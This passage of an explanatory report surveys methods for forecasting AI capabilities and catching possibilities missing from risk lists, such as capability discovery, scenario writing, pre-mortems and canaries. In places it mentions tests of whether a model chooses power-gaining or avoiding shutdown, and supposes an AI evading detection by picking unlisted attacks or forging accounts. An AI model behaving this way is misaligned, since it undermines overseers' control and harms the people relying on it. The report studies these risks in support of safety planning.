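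The researchers tested this by using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for as many as 90,000. For requests for dangerous information, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, against 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries. The researchers also gave a model up to 90,000 different job descriptions and tested whether it would choose to gain power or avoid being switched off in multiple-choice questions. When no description in the small sample had made either choice more likely than not, the forecast probability was off by 0.14 on average.

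These results are useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model. But ten queries are a small basis for a forecast, and the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, more so over longer ranges. The method also assumes that later queries will be the same kind as the test queries. That assumption will often be wrong, because attackers change their approach when something fails and ordinary users find new uses for a model.

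### Searching for abilities nobody has named

All of these methods need a named ability and a way to test for it. In the Ledger example, someone could have fine-tuned a small model to forge accounts and estimated when larger ones would do it unaided, but only after thinking of forgery. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) observes that some researchers use "emergent" for any ability that developers didn't explicitly train, whether or not it appeared suddenly. Such an ability could improve smoothly for years unnoticed because nobody was measuring it.

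Researchers have to search an existing model to find an ability that nobody has named. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a system in which one AI model, the "scientist", does most of this searching. The scientist is given a sample of earlier tasks and proposes a new type of task, written as a program with instructions and a scoring rule. It checks the program for errors and adjusts the difficulty. It then compares the proposal with the most similar earlier tasks and discards it if it isn't interestingly new. A "subject" model attempts the remaining tasks, and the system records what it consistently solves or fails.

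Lu's team first used OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles. They got 1,330 new tasks from 5,000 rounds, for about ten cents per task. The tasks fell into 25 groups, including puzzles, programming, legal texts and creative writing. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic riddle that the researchers couldn't find online, but failed at some tasks that looked trivial, such as doing three arithmetic operations in a row.

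They checked the results by asking people recruited online to look at the tasks and answers. The participants considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic marks agreed fairly well with theirs, with an F1 score of 0.86 (a measure of agreement on which answers were correct, where 1 is perfect), but were slightly too generous. Agreement was worse on tasks that people rated very difficult, which is a serious weakness for this purpose because an important new ability is likely to involve difficult tasks. People recruited online may not be able to mark those reliably either.

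One of the successes the researchers highlight is doubtful. GPT-4o had to describe a solid object from its front, side and top views. Read literally, the front view makes the object seven units tall and the side view makes it five. GPT-4o described a pyramid five units tall and didn't mention the conflict.

The search was also far from complete, since about 20% of proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds. When the researchers made Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 the scientist and kept GPT-4o as the subject, they got 46 groups containing 2,873 new tasks, many of them stranger than the tasks GPT-4o had proposed. The results therefore depend a good deal on which model proposes the tasks, and Lu's group recommends using several. All the tasks were single exchanges in text, so a search like this would miss anything that many agents do together over time.

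Forecasters could combine the two kinds of method by using the tasks that a present model fails as a list of abilities, then using fine-tuning or finer scoring to estimate when a later model will manage each one. This would still miss any task that the scientist model never proposed.

### Abilities that appear after release

Testers can also miss an ability because they used the wrong prompt. *Elicitation* means getting a model to show what it can do, and people often get better at it after a model is finished. Years before the first reasoning models came out, Wei and colleagues compared the same LaMDA models with and without prompts that led them to write a chain of thought. On mathematics problems, the largest models did better when they wrote one. Anyone who had tested them only with ordinary prompts would have underestimated them.

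Testing a new technique on small models doesn't reliably show whether it will help larger ones. Chain-of-thought prompting gave no advantage below about 10²³ FLOP of training, so a researcher with only small models would have dismissed it. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse, and began to help only at around 100 billion. But another group soon got similar instruction-following from smaller models of a different design, so a better method can lower thresholds like these.

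Even a few examples in the prompt can greatly affect how well a model performs. Berti and colleagues describe a test in which Sheng Lu and colleagues (2023) gave 22 tasks to four model families. Without examples, the models did little better than guessing on all but two. Tools and surrounding software can make a similar difference, as the two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra show.

Before a model's release, testers can try to find abilities that users might later discover by fine-tuning the model to show them. If it succeeds after very little training, users may well find a prompt that works too. However, Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning reveals an ability the model already had or helps to create it. Jones and colleagues add that testers who deliberately search for a behaviour may find cases too rare to matter, or look in the wrong place and miss common ones.

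People may not learn what a model can do until long after its release. A poor score on release day reflects both the model and the prompts used that day, so testers need to retest old models when better prompts and tools appear. Saved tasks make this fairly easy. Lu, Hu and Clune, for example, reran all 1,330 of GPT-4o's tasks on a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, without changing the instructions or the scoring.

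## Procedures for finding possibilities missing from a list

Lu, Hu and Clune used one AI model to search another for unexpected abilities. Most people who want to know what a forecast omits still have to ask other people. Russo and Kolzow found that people overlook causes that don't come to mind, so a procedure that brings more causes to mind ought to help. Several such procedures exist, but there is little evidence on whether the resulting lists cover more of what later happens.

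### Dark speculation

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose that some people write detailed stories about AI catastrophes while others estimate how likely and how costly each one would be. They divide possible events into three classes:

- Observed events have already happened.
- Imagined events haven't happened, but somebody has described them in enough detail for others to assess them.
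- Unimagined events are ones that nobody has thought of. The paper's label for them is Latin for "God alone knows".

The stories are meant to move events out of the unimagined class before they happen. Events can only move towards the observed class, because the model assumes that nobody forgets a written story.

The idea comes from terrorism insurance. A US government programme makes insurers estimate their losses from invented attacks. One scenario describes a kind of attack that had never happened, in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta on a Tuesday morning. It specifies the street corner, the amount of material and the wind direction.

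For AI, Carpenter and colleagues suggest a repeating cycle:

1. An agency, which could be a government body, a charity or an insurer, writes a story about one catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters, people who price insurance, estimates how often such an event would happen and what it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters also update their estimates for events that really occur.
4. The agency combines all the estimates into one figure for the risk.
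5. It publishes the story and the new figure.
6. It writes another story, and the cycle starts again.

A good story includes at least one moment when somebody could have prevented the disaster. For example, if a terrorist in the story starts by asking an AI model for help with a poison, officials can plan how to detect such requests.

Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers and underwriters apart so that the underwriters can be sceptical and give a frightening story a very low probability. A writer who has spent weeks making a disaster believable might find it hard to judge the story that way.

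### A worked estimate

The expected yearly loss from a kind of event is its yearly frequency, λ, multiplied by its average cost, ξ. The agency adds these up for observed and imagined events. An analyst who does no organised speculation still knows about past events, and would have thought of each imagined one anyway with some probability, π. On average, that analyst's estimate differs from the agency's by this amount for each imagined event:

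(π − 1) × λ × ξ

Suppose a government insures companies against AI failures in accounting. Past failures have cost $20 million a year, and the writers come up with three new kinds:

| Imagined event | λ (per year) | ξ | λ × ξ | π | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged accounts bring down a bank | 0.02 | $5 billion | $100 million | 0.3 | −$70 million |
| AI agents disable a payment system | 0.01 | $8 billion | $80 million | 0.5 | −$40 million |
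| Many auditors rely on one faulty model | 0.05 | $400 million | $20 million | 0.1 | −$18 million |

The agency estimates $220 million a year, and the other analyst estimates $92 million on average. Counting only past events would give $20 million.

However, the formula compares the analyst's estimate with the agency's, which may itself be wrong. Suppose forged accounts would bring down a bank once in 500 years, not once in 50 as the underwriters said. The true expected loss from all four kinds of event is then $130 million. The agency's estimate is $90 million too high and the analyst's is only $38 million too low, so the exercise has made the estimate worse. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the underwriters' loss estimates but assume that these errors average out to zero.

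They also conclude that speculation helps most in the early rounds and when people would have noticed few of the risks by themselves. The agency should stop once another story is no longer worth producing, and start again if new kinds of risk appear.

Nobody has tested these procedures on AI forecasts. The paper contains proofs but no data on whether the procedure improves estimates, and Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to find out is to try it. The Atlanta exercise is weaker support than it seems, because insurers mainly estimate losses and don't have to estimate how likely the attack is, which is harder. A bomb at that exact corner on that exact morning has almost no chance of happening, so to estimate a frequency, underwriters must decide which wider group of events the scenario represents, such as radioactive car bombs in any American city. A different choice could change the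 estimate enormously.

The model also treats catastrophes as independent events, although the discovery of one new method may lead to several attacks. An AI system trying to avoid detection might choose something that no published story covers. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some stories secret, though this would make it harder for their writers to learn from one another.

### From catastrophes to capabilities

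These formulas suit disasters because financial losses can be added together and the same kind of disaster can happen repeatedly. A capability usually arrives once and stays, may do more good than harm, and has no obvious price. A forecaster would need to replace the frequency with the probability that the capability arrives by some date, and the financial loss with a rating of importance.

The writers would need two kinds of story. One would describe how a system reached 90 on Ledger by a route that wasn't on the list, which could reduce the number of unlisted routes. The other would describe what people did with such systems afterwards, which could reveal unlisted outcomes such as forgery.

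The forecaster also has to allow for overlap between routes. Suppose three new routes have a 10%, 5% and 5% chance of reaching 90 by 2030. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 19%. If all three depend on the same advance in chips, the chance could be as low as 10%.

The procedure is easier to test on capabilities than on catastrophes because new capabilities arrive far more often. A forecasting group could use it for two or three years and check whether its list covered more of the new capabilities than the list of a group without story writers.

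### The pre-mortem

Project teams use a simpler exercise, the *pre-mortem*, which the psychologist Gary Klein made popular. The leader asks the team to imagine that the plan has failed. Each member works alone to write down reasons for the failure, and then the team reads them out and revises the plan. People with doubts can say so without seeming disloyal, since everyone has to explain the failure.

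There is modest evidence for telling a team that its plan has failed instead of asking whether it might. In 1989 Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave longer explanations, with more concrete events, when they treated an outcome as certain, though longer explanations aren't necessarily correct.

The prompt's wording determines which kind of miss the exercise can reduce. A prompt such as "It is January 2028, and the best Ledger score was far above our range. What happened?" should help with interval misses, and some of the answers will probably be unlisted routes. It is unlikely to make anyone think of forgery, because it is only about the score. A better prompt for unlisted outcomes would be "All our predictions came true, and the people who relied on them were still badly prepared. Why?"

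### Morphological analysis

*Morphological analysis* generates possibilities systematically, so it depends less on the analyst's imagination. The analyst chooses a few variables, lists the possible values of each, writes out every combination, and removes the impossible ones. Any remaining combination that matches nothing in the forecast is a candidate for the list.

For Ledger, the variables might be whether the model is larger than today's, what help it has (nothing, more working time or a rule-based program), and whether an auditor or a fraudster is using it. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations, and the original forecaster's two pathways cover two of them. The other ten include a small model with a rule-based program, which was the unlisted route, and six in which a fraudster uses the system. This example makes the method look better than it is, because anyone who knows what the forecaster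 missed can choose variables that reveal it.

With more variables, nobody can read all the combinations. The research group Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues with 14 variables and 47 values in total, which produced 15,116,544 combinations. Kilian's group surveyed experts about each variable and used a computer to find four scenarios that represented clusters of the answers. Convergence Analysis points out that the four scenarios are only as good a guide to the future as the experts' forecasts. The problem is worse for someone looking for omissions, because this method tends to remove possibilities the experts hadn't expected.

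Analysts also discard combinations for practical reasons. The Centre for Future Generations drew its five scenarios from the 512 combinations of nine yes-or-no variables. None of the five has powerful, freely downloadable models without large-scale misuse. The Centre omitted this possibility because misuse mattered more to policymakers, "not because it is unlikely".

Morphological analysis can find unlisted routes and outcomes that combine familiar parts, but it can't supply a missing variable. For example, no combination of the variables in Cotra's 2020 forecast would have described a reasoning model.

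### Mapping warning signs

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, suggest looking for early signs that a major change is coming. They call these signs canaries, after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. Their method has three steps:

1. Experts name the milestones on the way to some event, such as AI that matches people at every task.
2. They draw a diagram together that shows which milestones depend on which others.
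3. The milestones that many others depend on become the canaries.

The method assumes that some advances unlock many others. Cremer and Whittlestone cite training methods for many-layered neural networks, which arguably led to fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. In the Ledger case, a system that can reliably check whether accounts balance is closer both to finding errors and to forging accounts that look right. Someone who drew arrows from the checking skill to both of these abilities would watch that skill closely.

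A canary can give some warning of an unlisted route, but only if that route passes through the same milestone. Forecasters could also use canaries to reduce interval misses, by moving their predicted dates earlier when a canary appears sooner than expected.

Cremer and Whittlestone describe their method as a prototype. An earlier version of their paper, *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), includes results from a first attempt to use the method. Neither paper shows that people who watched canaries were less surprised than people who didn't, which would take years to establish.

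More recent interviews suggest a difficulty with the first step. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports what evidence would greatly change researchers' minds about AI taking over AI research. The most common answers concerned coding, and several people cited the time horizon measure that METR had introduced only about five months before. One participant wanted to see 10,000 lines of code without a mistake, and another wanted AI that made researchers ten times as productive. Two gave the less familiar answer that AI companies might start keeping their best models for internal use. That may be a valuable sign, since no benchmark would show it, but a survey that kept only the most popular answers would have dropped it.

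### Horizon scanning

*Horizon scanning* means searching widely and regularly for early signs of change. A team collects reports from journals, patents, news and specialists in other fields, discards what is well known, groups the rest, and asks experts to rate what might matter.

Scanning suits developments that someone has described but prominent forecasters have ignored. A good scanner might have found Kokotajlo's 2021 description of reasoning models, or Sotala's chapter on commercial pressure to release AI. The same search would have turned up hundreds of ideas that came to nothing, so rating the ideas matters at least as much as collecting them.

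In 2009, conservation scientists listed 15 emerging issues in a scan, and ten years later they reviewed their own list. They judged that five issues, including microplastic pollution, had become widely important and that three hadn't emerged. That is a respectable result for a list meant to contain little-known issues, but it doesn't measure how many important issues the list missed.

### What governments and developers do

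Sarma and colleagues recommend setting triggers for reassessment, but they warn against tying them to automatic responses. AI systems have already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. People also disagree about what a milestone means once AI systems reach it. A trigger should therefore prompt officials to review their assumptions without committing them to a particular response.

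The suggested indicators fall into five areas: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, automation of AI research, economic usefulness, spending on computation, and capabilities that affect national security. The suggested timing of the response also differs by policy area. Security measures should begin once a capability has been demonstrated, even if the company has not yet released the model. Help for displaced workers can wait until effects on jobs are visible, although governments need years to build the programmes that provide it.

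Triggers of this kind mostly help with the timing of developments that someone has already listed. Forecasters could also agree to search again for missing possibilities whenever two important developments in a year match nothing on the list.

AI developers also keep lists of risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, contains the company's rules for managing severe risks. The first version tracked four categories and committed OpenAI to keep looking for "unknown unknowns", categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified. The April 2025 revision removed persuasion from the tracked categories and set criteria for tracking a risk once someone has noticed it, including that the risk be severe and measurable. Risks that don't qualify can go on a second list for further research. Requiring measurement makes sense for a rule with thresholds, but it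 makes newly discovered risks harder to track because there is often no test for them at first.

### Do vivid stories make events seem likelier?

Support theory suggests that a long, frightening story could inflate the estimate even if it contains no new evidence, because it names so many parts of what might happen. Carpenter and colleagues take this seriously because an inflated estimate could lead a regulator to delay or ban a useful technology.

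Their main answer is to separate writers from underwriters. In their model, this works if the underwriters lower their frequency estimates enough as a story becomes more exaggerated, but fails if they are as anxious as the writers. The danger is greatest in the early rounds because the agency averages the estimates from repeated stories about one kind of risk. One estimate that is $1 billion too high raises the average by $500 million after two stories, but by only $50 million after 20.

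This is only a partial answer, because the underwriters read the stories too. They may be calmer than the writers and still give too much weight to what they have just read. It would help to show some of them only a short, dry summary and compare their estimates with those of the underwriters who read the full stories.

Forecasters can also add up the chances they give to individual stories and compare the total with their estimate for everything off the list. Suppose they collect ten stories, each about a different new route being the first to reach 90 on Ledger, and give each a 4% chance. Only one route can be first, so the chances add up to 40%. If they had earlier given 15% to everything off the list, at least one of the two numbers is wrong. They may have underestimated the unlisted routes at first, or they may have found the stories more convincing than they should have.

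### Does a longer list make people too confident?

A forecaster who has spent months adding to a list may come to believe that little is missing. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge in a note that someone who speculates may underestimate the unimagined risks, whereas someone who has never speculated might assume they are very large. They leave these risks out of their comparison because neither person can detect them. That is reasonable for comparing two estimates of known risks, but a regulator has to deal with the unimagined risks too, and might prepare less after seeing an impressive list.

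Forecasters can estimate how many possibilities are still missing by comparing lists from two teams that worked separately. Suppose the first team lists 30 possible developments, the second lists 24, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of everything that such teams could think of, those 24 entries are 40% of a total of 60. The two lists together contain 42, so about 18 are missing. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking some fish, releasing them and seeing how many they catch again.

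The estimate of 18 missing developments is probably too low, because two teams that read the same newsletters will think of the same things, which increases the overlap and makes the lists look more complete than they are. The method also can't account for developments that neither team could have thought of. The estimate is still a reason not to treat the 42 entries as a complete list.

### Planning for what stays off the list

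All these procedures try to improve what people believe might happen. *Robust planning* instead looks for actions that work acceptably in many different futures, including some that nobody has described. A regulator might compare two plans by the share of the harm from Ledger-type systems that each would prevent:

| Plan | A very large model reaches 90 | A small model reaches 90 | Something nobody listed |
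|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the largest training runs | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Employ investigators who can examine any system | 40% | 40% | 40% |

If the first future has an 80% chance, monitoring prevents 64% of the harm on average and the investigators prevent 40%. The investigators do better on average only if the chance of the first future is below 50%. But monitoring prevents nothing in the other two futures, so a cautious regulator might choose the investigators despite a worse average. The last 40% in the table is a guess, because nobody can calculate how well investigators would deal with something nobody has described.

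Adding a missing possibility to the list can change which plan looks best. For example, a regulator who learns about the small model can redirect the monitoring, which may be cheaper than hiring investigators. If the search finds nothing, the reason for hiring investigators is unchanged.

Sarma and colleagues count technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, trend tracking and international forums among the investments worth making whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a different approach. These investments depend less on any particular AI design because they build institutions that can study whatever turns up. By contrast, strict near-term safety rules assume that powerful AI is coming soon, and a wait-and-see policy on jobs assumes that it isn't.

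Robustness also has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues point out that someone can defend almost any precaution by citing a possible catastrophe, and that money spent on speculative dangers isn't available for present ones. Badly designed rules can also favour large companies over small ones. General-purpose plans still rely on assumptions. The investigators, for example, can do little about a system that a company uses only internally and won't let them examine.
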